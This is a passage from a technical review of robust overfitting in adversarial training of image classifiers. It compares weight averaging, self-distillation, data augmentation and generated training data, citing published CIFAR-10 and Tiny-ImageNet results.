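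Simulations with 2 to 22 training examples agreed with this condition. Zhang and colleagues also report results consistent with it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet images with added noise. The attack in the simulations was mild, though, with a base budget of 5% of the signal's length.

The guarantee has to fail at large perturbation budgets. Zhang and colleagues prove that any classifier has a robust error of at least 25% once the budget reaches the signal's full length. The guarantee actually fails at a smaller budget, because the two class signals are at right angles. A perturbation of about 71% of their length can move either signal to the midpoint between them, where no classifier can tell them apart.

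### Why the conclusions differ

The results do not contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about the data and the attack.

| Work | Data | Budget | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Separated classes, possibly without any pattern | Any below half the separation | A robust network can need exponential size |
| Li and Li | Signal and noise patches | Almost the whole signal | Training ends with high clean accuracy and little robustness |
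| Schmidt and colleagues | Two overlapping clouds | Small compared with the noise in each input | Robustness needs more examples as dimension grows |
| Clarysse and colleagues | One signal input, fewer examples than inputs | Less than the signal, and aimed at it | A larger training budget lowers robust accuracy |
| Shi and colleagues | Separated classes with smooth probabilities | Below a sixth of the smallest distance between training inputs | Robust overfitted networks exist |
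| Zhang and colleagues | Signal and noise patches | Limited relative to the signal | Training can find a robust overfitted network |

The comparison between the two patch models is the most informative, because they use similar data but lead to opposite conclusions. Their networks and training losses differ, but the main reason is probably the attack budget. With a large budget, the attack removes nearly all the signal and leaves the network little to fit except noise, while a small budget leaves enough signal to learn from.

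CIFAR-10 lies somewhere between these extremes. The usual budget of 8/255 is too small to make images from different classes identical. But pixel distance is only a rough measure of how strong the class signal is, and attacks probably weaken that signal much more in some images than in others. A network could then learn robust features from the clear images and memorize the ambiguous ones, which would fit Chengyu Dong and colleagues' finding that removing low-quality images ends the decline.

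## Do averaged weights and softened labels prevent it?

Averaged weights and softened labels each raise peak robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one to two points, but neither reliably prevents the decline that follows. Averaging mostly delays the decline. Softened labels can almost eliminate it or fail to reduce it at all, depending largely on how confident the labels are for the hardest training images.

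### How weight averaging works

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, whose weights are an average of those visited during training. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, used an exponential moving average. After each training step, they updated the averaged weights θ′ from the current weights θ:

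$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\,\theta'+(1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Training continues from θ as usual, and only the evaluation uses θ′.

With a decay τ of 0.995, each update moves the average 0.5% of the way towards the current weights. The weights from k steps ago make up 0.005 × 0.995ᵏ of the average, so the latest 200 steps account for about 63% of it and the latest 1,000 for more than 99%. The effective window is 1/(1 − τ), or 200 steps.

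Two papers can report the same decay of 0.995 but average the weights over very different stretches of training. A decay of 0.995 per step gives a window of about 200 steps, which is about half an epoch in the standard CIFAR-10 recipe. In their final recipe, Gowal and colleagues set the decay to 0.995 per 1,024 images, or eight of the usual batches of 128, so their window covers about 205,000 images, or four epochs.

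Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), a method from 2018, instead saves the weights at regular intervals late in training and gives every saved copy the same share. After n copies, the update is

$$\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}}\leftarrow\frac{n\,\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}}+\theta}{n+1}$$

The Moreau-envelope method described earlier ends with an equal average of this kind.

Averaging the weights can help because training on small batches makes them fluctuate. Suppose the best value of one weight is 1.0 and training keeps moving the weight between 0.9 and 1.1. The average is usually closer to 1.0 than the weight itself. But if the value that best fits the perturbed training images drifts to 1.5 later in the run, the average drifts there too.

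Averaging cannot repair a run whose recent weights have all overfitted. If robust accuracy peaks at epoch 103 of 200, weights from before the peak make up less than one part in ten billion of the final exponential moving average, even with a four-epoch window. SWA keeps more of the early weights, but if it saves a copy after every epoch from 100 to 200, nearly all the copies come from after the peak.

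### What averaging adds on its own

Gowal and colleagues tested weight averaging on a Wide ResNet 28-10, trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with two AutoAttack components and a further attack aimed at each wrong class. Averaging raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points from 50.80%, and switching from PGD training to TRADES added 1.11 points. With 500,000 extra unlabelled photographs, averaging added only 0.73 points.

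The larger gain is well above the noise, since robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.23 points over ten baseline runs. The gain may be slightly overstated, because several decay rates were tried and the better of two networks was kept for each.

All these figures come from checkpoints chosen on validation images, so they show peak performance, not performance at the end of training. In the published curves, the averaged network stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact choice of checkpoint matters less. It also reached about 50% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD early in training, while the learning rate was still high, which fits the jitter explanation.

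Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, combined averaging with image augmentation, which the next section covers.

### Labels from a teacher

Self-distillation changes the training targets instead of the weights. The teacher is either a network of the same design as the student or a weight-averaged copy of the student. It predicts a probability for each class, and the student trains on those probabilities, usually mixed with the original label.

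Suppose the teacher's scores for a picture of a cat are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck. A temperature of 2 halves these scores, which softens the prediction.

| Training label | Cat (%) | Dog (%) | Truck (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher, temperature 1 | 86.7 | 11.7 | 1.6 |
| Teacher, temperature 2 | 66.5 | 24.5 | 9.0 |
| 80% teacher at temperature 2, 20% original | 73.2 | 19.6 | 7.2 |

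The original label assigns dog and truck the same probability, but the mixed label assigns dog a higher one because this cat looks more like a dog than a truck. Label smoothing doesn't capture this similarity, because it assigns the same probability to every wrong class.

### Learned smoothening

In 2021, Chen and colleagues combined self-distillation with SWA and called the method learned smoothening. According to *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression*, AI-SCHOLAR's summary of their paper, the loss has three weighted parts: the ordinary adversarial loss and two distillation losses, one from an adversarially trained teacher and one from a normally trained teacher. In Chen and colleagues' code, the teachers are the adversarially trained ResNet-18 with the best robust accuracy and the normally trained one with the best clean accuracy. The method therefore needs two extra training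 runs, one of them adversarial.

Chen and colleagues report that learned smoothening raises clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points and robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points across five image datasets. The baseline is presumably early-stopped training, because a comparison with fully trained networks would show much larger gains in robust accuracy. The method thus adds little robustness beyond early stopping and mainly improves clean accuracy. They also attacked their networks with adversarial examples made for other networks, to check that the gains did not come from gradients that weaken PGD.

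Chengyu Dong and colleagues' tests, described earlier, suggest how much distillation helps without weight averaging. With one robust teacher and the temperature and mixing weight that Chen's group used, distillation removed more than half of the decline on CIFAR-10. Tuning those two settings removed nearly all of it.

### A teacher that changes during training

*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023) avoids the extra training runs by using the moving average of the student's own weights as the teacher. Its method, ADR, derives a label from the teacher's prediction for the clean image and uses that label for both training and the attack.

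On CIFAR-10, ADR lowers the temperature from 2.5 to 2 during training and raises the teacher's share of the label, λ, from 0.7 to 0.95. It therefore softens the teacher's predictions most, and gives them the least weight, at the start of training, when the teacher is least accurate. If the teacher gives a wrong class a probability that is higher than the true class's by g, ADR lowers the teacher's share for that image to λ − g. For example, suppose λ is 0.95 and the softened prediction for an image of a cat is 40% cat, 50% dog and 10% truck. The teacher's share falls to 0.85, and the label becomes 49% cat, 42.5% dog and 8.5% truck.

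This rule always leaves the correct class on top. Its lead over the teacher's choice is

$$(1-\lambda)(1+g)+g^2$$

which is 6.5 points in the example. If g exceeds λ, the teacher's share is zero and the original label remains.

The table gives results for ResNet-18 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Dataset | Training method | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Clean accuracy, best → final (%) |
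|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 48.81 | 43.19 | 5.62 | 82.52 → 83.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD with ADR | 50.38 | 47.18 | 3.20 | 82.41 → 85.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 50.10 | 48.17 | 1.93 | 82.95 → 82.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES with ADR | 51.02 | 50.40 | 0.62 | 83.40 → 83.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 24.95 | 19.66 | 5.29 | 55.81 → 56.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD with ADR | 26.87 | 24.23 | 2.64 | 56.10 → 56.95 |
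| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 24.71 | 23.78 | 0.93 | 56.37 → 56.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES with ADR | 26.42 | 25.15 | 1.27 | 56.54 → 54.42 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD | 18.06 | 15.86 | 2.20 | 45.87 → 49.35 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD with ADR | 19.46 | 18.83 | 0.63 | 48.19 → 47.65 |

ADR raises the peak in every pair, but with PGD training on CIFAR-10 more than half of the decline remains. In this setting, ADR's final checkpoint is 1.6 points less robust than the best checkpoint of plain PGD training, so ADR does not replace early stopping. On CIFAR-100 with TRADES, ADR makes the decline slightly larger.

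*Soften to Defend*, published in 2024, proposes self-guided label refinement, another method that needs no external teacher. It first softens the one-hot labels, then adds information from self-distilled models as training proceeds. The method is motivated by a link between robust overfitting and the size of the gradient. In a plain adversarial training run with a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the paper shows a stationary phase and then a phase in which the gradient norm grows. It attributes the overfitting to memorized label noise. But Xu and Zhang also saw gradient noise grow after the learning rate cut, and their explanation does not involve wrong labels, so larger gradients are weak evidence for label noise.

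### How much each part adds

Wu and colleagues also combined ADR with weight averaging and AWP. The next table shows the accuracy of a Wide ResNet-34-10 under AutoAttack after PGD training. The row without additions matches the best-checkpoint results above, so the table shows gains in peak accuracy.

| Added to PGD training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (%) | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet (%) | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 (%) | CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet (%) |
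|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.81 | 52.12 | 24.95 | 28.45 |
| Averaging | 49.93 | 53.97 | 26.27 | 30.22 |
| ADR | 50.38 | 53.25 | 26.87 | 29.35 |
| Averaging and ADR | 50.85 | 54.10 | 27.51 | 30.46 |
| Averaging and AWP | 50.72 | 55.01 | 27.36 | 30.73 |
| All three | 51.18 | 55.26 | 28.50 | 31.60 |

The gains from averaging and ADR overlap. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, averaging alone adds 1.12 points and ADR alone adds 1.57, but together they add 2.04, less than the sum of 2.69. Soft labels help ResNet-18 more than averaging does, but averaging helps the Wide ResNet more. Once the Wide ResNet uses averaging, ADR adds only 0.13 points on CIFAR-10, less than the run-to-run variation that Gowal and colleagues measured. Wu and colleagues reused the ResNet-18 settings for the larger network, so better settings might increase ADR's share of the gain.

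The overlap matters when comparing methods. In the ADR paper's CIFAR-100 comparison, a ResNet-18 reaches 28.50%, against 26.0% to 26.4% for earlier soft-label methods, but that network also uses weight averaging and AWP. With ADR alone, it reaches 26.87%, about half a point above the recalibration method described earlier.

### When a robust teacher makes things worse

Soft labels can also make robust overfitting worse. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) found that a teacher taken from the best checkpoint reduced robust overfitting in the student, while one taken from the last checkpoint increased it. This may explain ADR's remaining decline. If ADR updates its average at every step, the average covers about half an epoch, so the teacher overfits along with the student just as the teacher's share of the label approaches 95%.

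Other soft-label methods fit this pattern. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues' regularizer, which averages predictions over about ten epochs, left a drop of 1.01 points on CIFAR-10. The recalibration method, which uses a fixed teacher, left a drop of 0.25 points, compared with 3.20 for ADR. The three methods also differ in their losses and settings, so the ordering is only suggestive.

Lee and Chung compared many public robust networks as teachers and found that more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students. They trace this to training images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. To find these images, they trained 60 networks of each design on CIFAR-10, with ten random starts for each of six training methods, and looked for images that all 60 misclassified under attack when each network was at its peak robustness. They found 5,217 such images for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for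 a Wide ResNet 34-10.

Lee and Chung call these images robustly unlearnable. The name is a little strong, because a long PGD training run eventually fits most of its training images. They claim that the student can fit these images only by memorizing noise. A larger teacher's confidence about them may be justified, for example because it uses a feature that the student lacks the capacity to represent.

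The mechanism is visible in the loss. With two classes, let q be the probability that the teacher assigns to the correct class and p the student's probability under attack. The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's score is

$$p-q$$

If the student cannot use the relevant feature, p starts near 50%. An uncertain teacher also gives 50%, so the gradient is close to zero and the student barely changes. When a confident teacher gives nearly 100%, the gradient keeps updating the student until it learns to recognize that particular image from something in it.

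Lee and Chung prove this for a two-layer network on artificial data similar to Li and Li's, with one robust feature that the student can learn and another that it cannot. The student learns the first feature with either teacher. With the uncertain teacher, its robust test error then approaches zero, even though training lasts long enough for memorization to occur in the other cases. With the confident teacher or ordinary one-hot labels, the student memorizes noise and its robust error ends near 50% or higher. Because the student learns the useful feature before it memorizes the noise, this model offers a reason why robust accuracy peaks and then declines, which Li and Li's did not.

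CIFAR-10 is far from meeting the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires roughly as many values per image patch as the square of the number of training images, or 2.5 billion for 50,000 images. It also allows only a handful of unlearnable images. That could explain why, in tests by Chengyu Dong and colleagues, the Wide ResNet overfits about as much as ResNet-18 despite having 70% fewer unlearnable images. But it also means counting these images would not predict the size of the decline.

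An experiment with real images supports this more directly. Lee and Chung built CIFAR-10 training sets from images that ResNet-18 learns reliably, then replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. As that share grew, robust overfitting got worse both in PGD training and with a confident teacher. With an uncertain teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable even at 20%.

They then compared two teachers across five distillation methods. The teachers differed in the entropy of their predictions, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads over the classes. On the unlearnable images, one teacher had an average entropy of 0.059, about that of a prediction with 99% on one class. The other averaged 1.882, close to an even choice among six or seven classes.

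| Average over five methods | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Final clean accuracy (%) | 84.33 | 85.10 |
| Final accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | 40.68 | 50.59 |
| Drop from peak robust accuracy (points) | 7.23 | 0.53 |
| Final robust generalization gap (points) | 53.20 | 28.13 |

The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method. Every student of the uncertain teacher was more robust under AutoAttack than every student of the confident one. The teachers also differ in network size and training data, so this comparison alone does not isolate the effect of confidence. The broader survey of public networks adds evidence that confidence matters, since the teacher's entropy on these images correlated strongly with the student's final robustness.

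Anyone choosing a teacher can approximate the test with little compute. Lee and Chung train one network with PGD, collect the images it misclassifies at its peak, and measure each candidate teacher's entropy on those images under a 10-step attack.

### Better labels, flatter solutions or less confidence?

Lowering confidence on every image does not by itself prevent robust overfitting. In Stutz and colleagues' tests, robust accuracy under AutoAttack still fell by 7.2 points with label smoothing, which lowers confidence this way, compared with 8.2 points without it. ADR would be equivalent to label smoothing at an infinite temperature, and Wu and colleagues got better results at moderate temperatures.

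Low confidence appears to matter most on images that the student could fit only by memorizing them. In Lee and Chung's model, the uncertain teacher protects the student even though it provides no information about the unlearnable images, while the confident teacher is right about them and does not protect the student. More accurate labels therefore do not seem to be the main benefit either. Information about which classes look alike may also help. Shuffling the probabilities of the wrong classes within each soft label would show how much, because it removes that information without changing the label's confidence.

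The role of flatness is harder to judge for soft labels than for weight averaging. ADR gives a flatter weight loss landscape than plain PGD training, but it also makes networks less confident, which can flatten the loss by itself. Weight averaging changes neither the labels nor the course of training, so its gain of 1.1 to 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 must come from where the averaged weights lie. That could be a flatter region or just a point nearer the middle of the weights' fluctuations during training.

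## Do augmentation and extra data prevent it?

On CIFAR-10, a few hundred thousand extra training images can end the decline in robust test accuracy. With 20 million, no decline appeared even in a run of 2,400 epochs. Augmentation, which alters the existing training images, shrinks the decline and can raise peak robust accuracy, but the benefit depends on the network and on how strongly it changes the images.

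In 2020, Rice and colleagues found that neither cutout nor mixup beat early stopping, but several groups have since reported gains from augmentation. The standard recipe already flips images at random and shifts them by a few pixels, so the 2020 tests measured only the effect of adding more augmentation. Tack and colleagues, in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), removed the flips and shifts and found that robust overfitting got worse. With no augmentation at all, robust accuracy rose only during the first 5% of training. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet 28-10 and found that its best robust accuracy was 53.66% with random shifts and 42.27% with no augmentation.

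### CutMix and weight averaging

CutMix copies a square patch from one training image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. If a 16 by 16 patch from a truck picture covers a quarter of a cat picture, the label becomes 75% cat and 25% truck. PGD attacks the image after the patch is added, because pasting it afterward would wipe out part of the perturbation.

In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues trained Wide ResNets with TRADES for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Without weight averaging, robust test accuracy stayed flat after the learning rate cut with CutMix but declined with either random shifts or cutout. But CutMix did not raise peak robust accuracy. Pooling the predictions of two CutMix networks gave 56.35%, 3.82 points more than a single one, which implies that a single network without averaging reached about 52.5%, roughly a point below the network trained with random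 shifts.

Averaging the weights moved CutMix ahead of random shifts. It raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points to 54.44% with random shifts, and by about 5 points to 57.50% with CutMix. These figures are for early-stopped networks under a mixture of strong attacks, and AutoAttack alone gave nearly the same result for CutMix. The CutMix network with averaged weights also kept improving until the end of training.

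Rebuffi and colleagues think averaging works like pooling the predictions of several networks, which helps most when the networks are equally good but make different mistakes. CutMix seems to provide such networks within a single run. Three checkpoints from one run had about the same robust accuracy, but on average each failed on 888 test images that the other two classified correctly. With random shifts, later checkpoints are worse, so including more of them eventually hurts, and the best averaging window was about 130 updates. Longer windows always helped CutMix.

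Other augmentations helped less. With averaging, mixup, AutoAugment and RandAugment all reached between 55% and 56%. Dropping three transformations that hurt robustness, such as inverting the colours, raised RandAugment to 56.51%, and adding this reduced version to CutMix gave 58.09%. The researchers suggest that robust networks need fine local detail, which CutMix preserves within each patch and mixup blurs.

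The CutMix gain was around 3 points or more on every Wide ResNet tested, but only 1.8 points on ResNet-18, where clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points. On SVHN the gain was 0.5 points. House-number photographs often contain several digits, so a pasted patch can easily make the label ambiguous.

### Can augmentation work without averaging?

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, argued that earlier augmentations had failed because they were too hard for the network or too uniform. They measured hardness with a ratio adapted from *Affinity and Diversity* (2020), a study of standard training:

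$$\text{hardness}=\frac{\text{robust accuracy on the original test images}}{\text{robust accuracy on the augmented test images}}$$

An augmentation's hardness is the robust accuracy of a network on the original images divided by its robust accuracy on the augmented images, where the network was trained without augmentation. One such network had 46.93% robust accuracy on the original images. Rotating the images by 12 degrees lowered this to about 35%, so the rotation had a hardness of 1.34.

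Harder augmentation generally reduced robust overfitting, but it improved robust accuracy only up to a point. Past that point both robust and clean accuracy fell, though clean accuracy had usually begun to fall earlier. Smaller networks reached that point with milder augmentation. The best cutout patch, for example, was 8 by 8 pixels for a very narrow Wide ResNet and 20 by 20 for a pre-activation ResNet-18.

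Increasing diversity had fewer drawbacks. Li and Spratling did this while keeping average hardness fixed, by using more kinds of transformation, varying where a patch fell, or varying the strength of the transformations. Using more kinds and more positions reduced the decline and raised both clean and robust final accuracy. Varying the strength raised clean accuracy for nearly all transformations but improved robustness for only a few.

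*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) also found that the variety of augmentations matters, on a version of CIFAR-10 with very uneven class sizes. Among RandAugment's transformations, only contrast improved robustness when used alone. Three others clearly reduced it on their own but helped as part of the full mixture.

Li and Spratling used these findings to design an augmentation called IDBH, short for "improved diversity and balanced hardness". It flips the image, crops it, moves the remaining piece to a random position, changes its colour or shape, and erases a random rectangle. The table shows their results for a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over three runs. The weak and strong versions of IDBH differ in hardness.

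| Augmentation | Without averaging, best → final (%) | Drop (points) | With averaging, best → final (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and shifts | 48.21 → 42.46 | 5.75 | 49.18 → 42.93 | 6.25 |
| Cutout | 49.18 → 47.75 | 1.43 | 50.18 → 48.76 | 1.42 |
| CutMix | 49.73 → 48.09 | 1.64 | 50.57 → 47.50 | 3.07 |
| AutoAugment | 49.15 → 48.71 | 0.44 | 49.53 → 49.59 | −0.06 |
| IDBH, weak | 50.34 → 48.94 | 1.40 | 51.73 → 49.88 | 1.85 |
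| IDBH, strong | 50.74 → 49.99 | 0.75 | 51.49 → 50.77 | 0.72 |

Without averaging, the strong version of IDBH finishes 1.8 points above the best checkpoint of the standard recipe. AutoAugment's final checkpoint beats that baseline by only 0.5 points. Tack and colleagues reported a much larger benefit from AutoAugment, but most of it disappeared when Li and Spratling replaced PGD with AutoAttack.

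IDBH is a different augmentation from CutMix, so its success does not contradict the finding that CutMix needs averaging. Averaging also raised the peak for both versions of IDBH. The CutMix results are harder to reconcile. In the table, CutMix raises the peak by 1.5 points without averaging, and averaging makes its decline larger. The two groups used different networks and training losses, and they mixed images differently. Rebuffi and colleagues made every patch size equally likely, while Li and Spratling's setting takes over 90% of the picture from a single image about three times in five. Li and Spratling's milder mixing may do less to prevent overfitting.

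Averaging raised the peak by about 1.0 point with flips and shifts, where the decline was largest, but by only 0.4 points with AutoAugment, where the decline was smallest. The table therefore gives little support to the idea that averaging helps most when the decline is small.

*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) gives another reason strong augmentation can fail. AutoAugment shifts the features of perturbed images more than those of clean ones, and the paper conjectures that complex augmentations cannot help unless training accounts for this difference. IDBH's gains suggest that choosing the right augmentation hardness may be enough. The right choice differs between networks, so *AROID* (2023) learns an augmentation policy for each image during training.

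### A smaller drop or a higher peak?

Augmentation can prevent the decline in robust accuracy and still leave the network less robust. When the very narrow Wide ResNet was trained with AutoAugment, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack did not fall, but it ended at 43.28%, below the 43.84% that the standard recipe reached after its decline. The augmented images were too hard for such a small network.

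The opposite happened with IDBH on a Wide ResNet 34-10. The next table gives Li and Spratling's results for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Training method | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 53.42 | 48.22 | 5.20 |
| IDBH, strong | 55.83 | 54.01 | 1.82 |
| IDBH, weak, with averaging | 57.70 | 54.10 | 3.60 |
| IDBH, weak, with AWP | 57.88 | 57.68 | 0.20 |
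| IDBH, weak, with both | 58.16 | 58.13 | 0.03 |

Weak IDBH with averaging reaches a higher peak accuracy than strong IDBH alone, but the two finish training at almost the same accuracy. AWP removes nearly all the remaining decline. On a network like this, early stopping is still useful with augmentation and averaging, but AWP makes it largely unnecessary.

The rest of the training recipe matters too. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) reports a small decline from best to final accuracy for IDBH in an earlier recipe, but no decline in the paper's own recipe.

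### Pseudo-labeled photographs

Extra photographs are more effective than augmentation against robust overfitting. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues introduced the set of 500,000 photographs that Rice and colleagues later used in their semi-supervised test. These photographs are pseudo-labeled, meaning that a classifier labeled them rather than a person.

When Rebuffi and colleagues added these images to the training of a Wide ResNet 28-10, the 40-step PGD curve no longer declined at all. They don't give the final accuracy as a number. With averaging, the early-stopped network reached 63.05%, compared with 54.44% without the extra photographs. The lack of a decline supports Rice and colleagues' view that the drop in their semi-supervised run was mostly noise.

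Adding CutMix to the extra photographs lowered accuracy by 1.0 point for the Wide ResNet 28-10 but raised it by 0.7 points, to 66.56%, for the much larger Wide ResNet 70-16. The smaller network probably had too little capacity to learn from both.

### Images from a generator

A generative model can supply new images when no suitable collection exists. Diffusion models, the usual choice, turn random noise into a picture in a series of small steps. Gowal and colleagues used 100 million such images in 2021. Their Wide ResNet 28-10 reached 63.38% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and their Wide ResNet 70-16 reached 66.11%. These are single figures for each model, so they don't show whether robustness peaked and then fell during training.

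Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind ReBAT, report both checkpoints in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. Their generator was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. They trained Wide ResNet 28-10 networks for 400 epochs with TRADES, weight averaging and mild label smoothing. Every epoch used 50,000 images, about 70% of them generated, so generating more images did not add weight updates.

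The table gives their AutoAttack results at 8/255. The second column, calculated from their settings, is the average number of times the network trained on each generated image.

| Generated images | Uses of each | Best epoch | Best → final robust accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91 | 54.37 → 45.29 | 9.08 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 55.71 → 48.85 | 6.86 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 58.85 → 53.42 | 5.43 |
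| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 59.91 → 59.11 | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 62.76 → 62.77 | −0.01 |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 63.35 → 63.50 | −0.15 |
| 50 million | Under 1 | 395 | 64.53 → 64.51 | 0.02 |

The first row shows that averaging and label smoothing do not prevent the decline in this recipe. Adding generated images steadily shrinks the decline, which disappears at 500,000 images. Adding more images beyond that still raises the peak, but slowly.

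All of these runs made the same number of updates on the same learning rate schedule, so a low learning rate does not cause a decline if the training set is large enough. The stability bound of Xiao and colleagues does not explain these results well, because its dominant term does not depend on the amount of data, which accounted for nearly all the difference between runs.

### Has the decline vanished or only moved?

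Smaller sets of generated images delay the decline. The best epoch moves from 91 without generated data to 171, 274 and 365 as the number of generated images grows to 200,000. In the runs with these smaller sets, robust accuracy peaked after the network had seen each generated image roughly 60 to 120 times, similar to the 91 times it saw each real image in the run without generated data. The run with 500,000 generated images ended after the network had seen each one only 28 times. The falling learning rate also affects when the peak comes, so this pattern is only suggestive.

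Wang and colleagues also trained for longer, using 20 million generated images.

| Generated images | Epochs | Best → final robust accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 54.57 → 44.89 |
| None | 800 | 53.13 → 44.58 |
| 20 million | 400 | 63.69 → 63.84 |
| 20 million | 1,200 | 66.31 → 66.60 |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 67.31 → 67.30 |

With enough data, longer training helps, as it does in standard training. Robust test accuracy had not declined even after 2,400 epochs, although the network had trained on each real image about 480 times. Real images made up only a fifth of each batch, which may have limited how closely the network could fit them.

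However, the network had trained on each generated image only about five times. At this rate, reaching 60 uses of each would take around 30,000 epochs, so the generated images may delay the decline beyond any practical run rather than prevent it. A shorter test would be to train on 500,000 generated images for 2,400 epochs, which would use each about 170 times.

These learning curves date from 2023, but small training sets still lead to robust overfitting. In 2026, Lee and Chung used ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10 and again found that robust test accuracy peaked and then declined.

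Once the decline is gone, more data helps only by raising peak robust accuracy, which also takes more training and a larger network. A Wide ResNet 70-16 trained for 2,000 epochs on 50 million generated images reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.25% on clean images. Augmentation beyond flips and shifts then adds little. With one million generated images, Wang and colleagues got 63.35% robust accuracy with flips and shifts, 63.24% with IDBH and 62.81% with CutMix.

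### What the extra images cost

Generated images don't necessarily make each epoch slower, but using them well takes many more epochs. The 2,400-epoch run processed twelve times as many images as the standard 200-epoch recipe. Wang and colleagues used four A100 graphics cards for the smaller network and eight for the larger one. Generating the images also takes computation. To get a set of one million images, they generated five million, using 20 steps for each, and kept the 20% that an ordinary classifier scored highest.

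Other methods require more computation per update. Li and Spratling point out that computation doubles for two methods that fill half of each batch with extra images, drawn from 500,000 photographs in one and 10 million synthetic images in the other. On Wide ResNets, those methods reached 59.53% and 60.60% accuracy under AutoAttack. IDBH with averaging and AWP reached 58.16% with no extra data, so most of that gain is available without new images. However, IDBH requires a search for a suitable hardness, and automating that search under adversarial training was too computationally demanding for its designers.

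The results also depend on the generator. Wang and colleagues varied the number of steps it used to produce each image and measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones. With one million images, robust accuracy was 57.78% at a distance of 35.5 and 63.35% at a distance of 1.8. Both exceed the 54.37% peak without generated data. Better images can also reduce the number needed. One million from the newer generator gave almost the same robust accuracy as Gowal and colleagues' 100 million, in a fifth as many epochs, though the two training methods differed in other ways.

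The generator may itself be trained on outside data. On Tiny-ImageNet, adding one million images from a generator trained only on that dataset's training images raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. Using a generator trained on the full ImageNet dataset raised it to 31.30%. Much of the larger gain probably came from the additional photographs used to train the generator, so a method that adds only generated images can still depend on a large real dataset.
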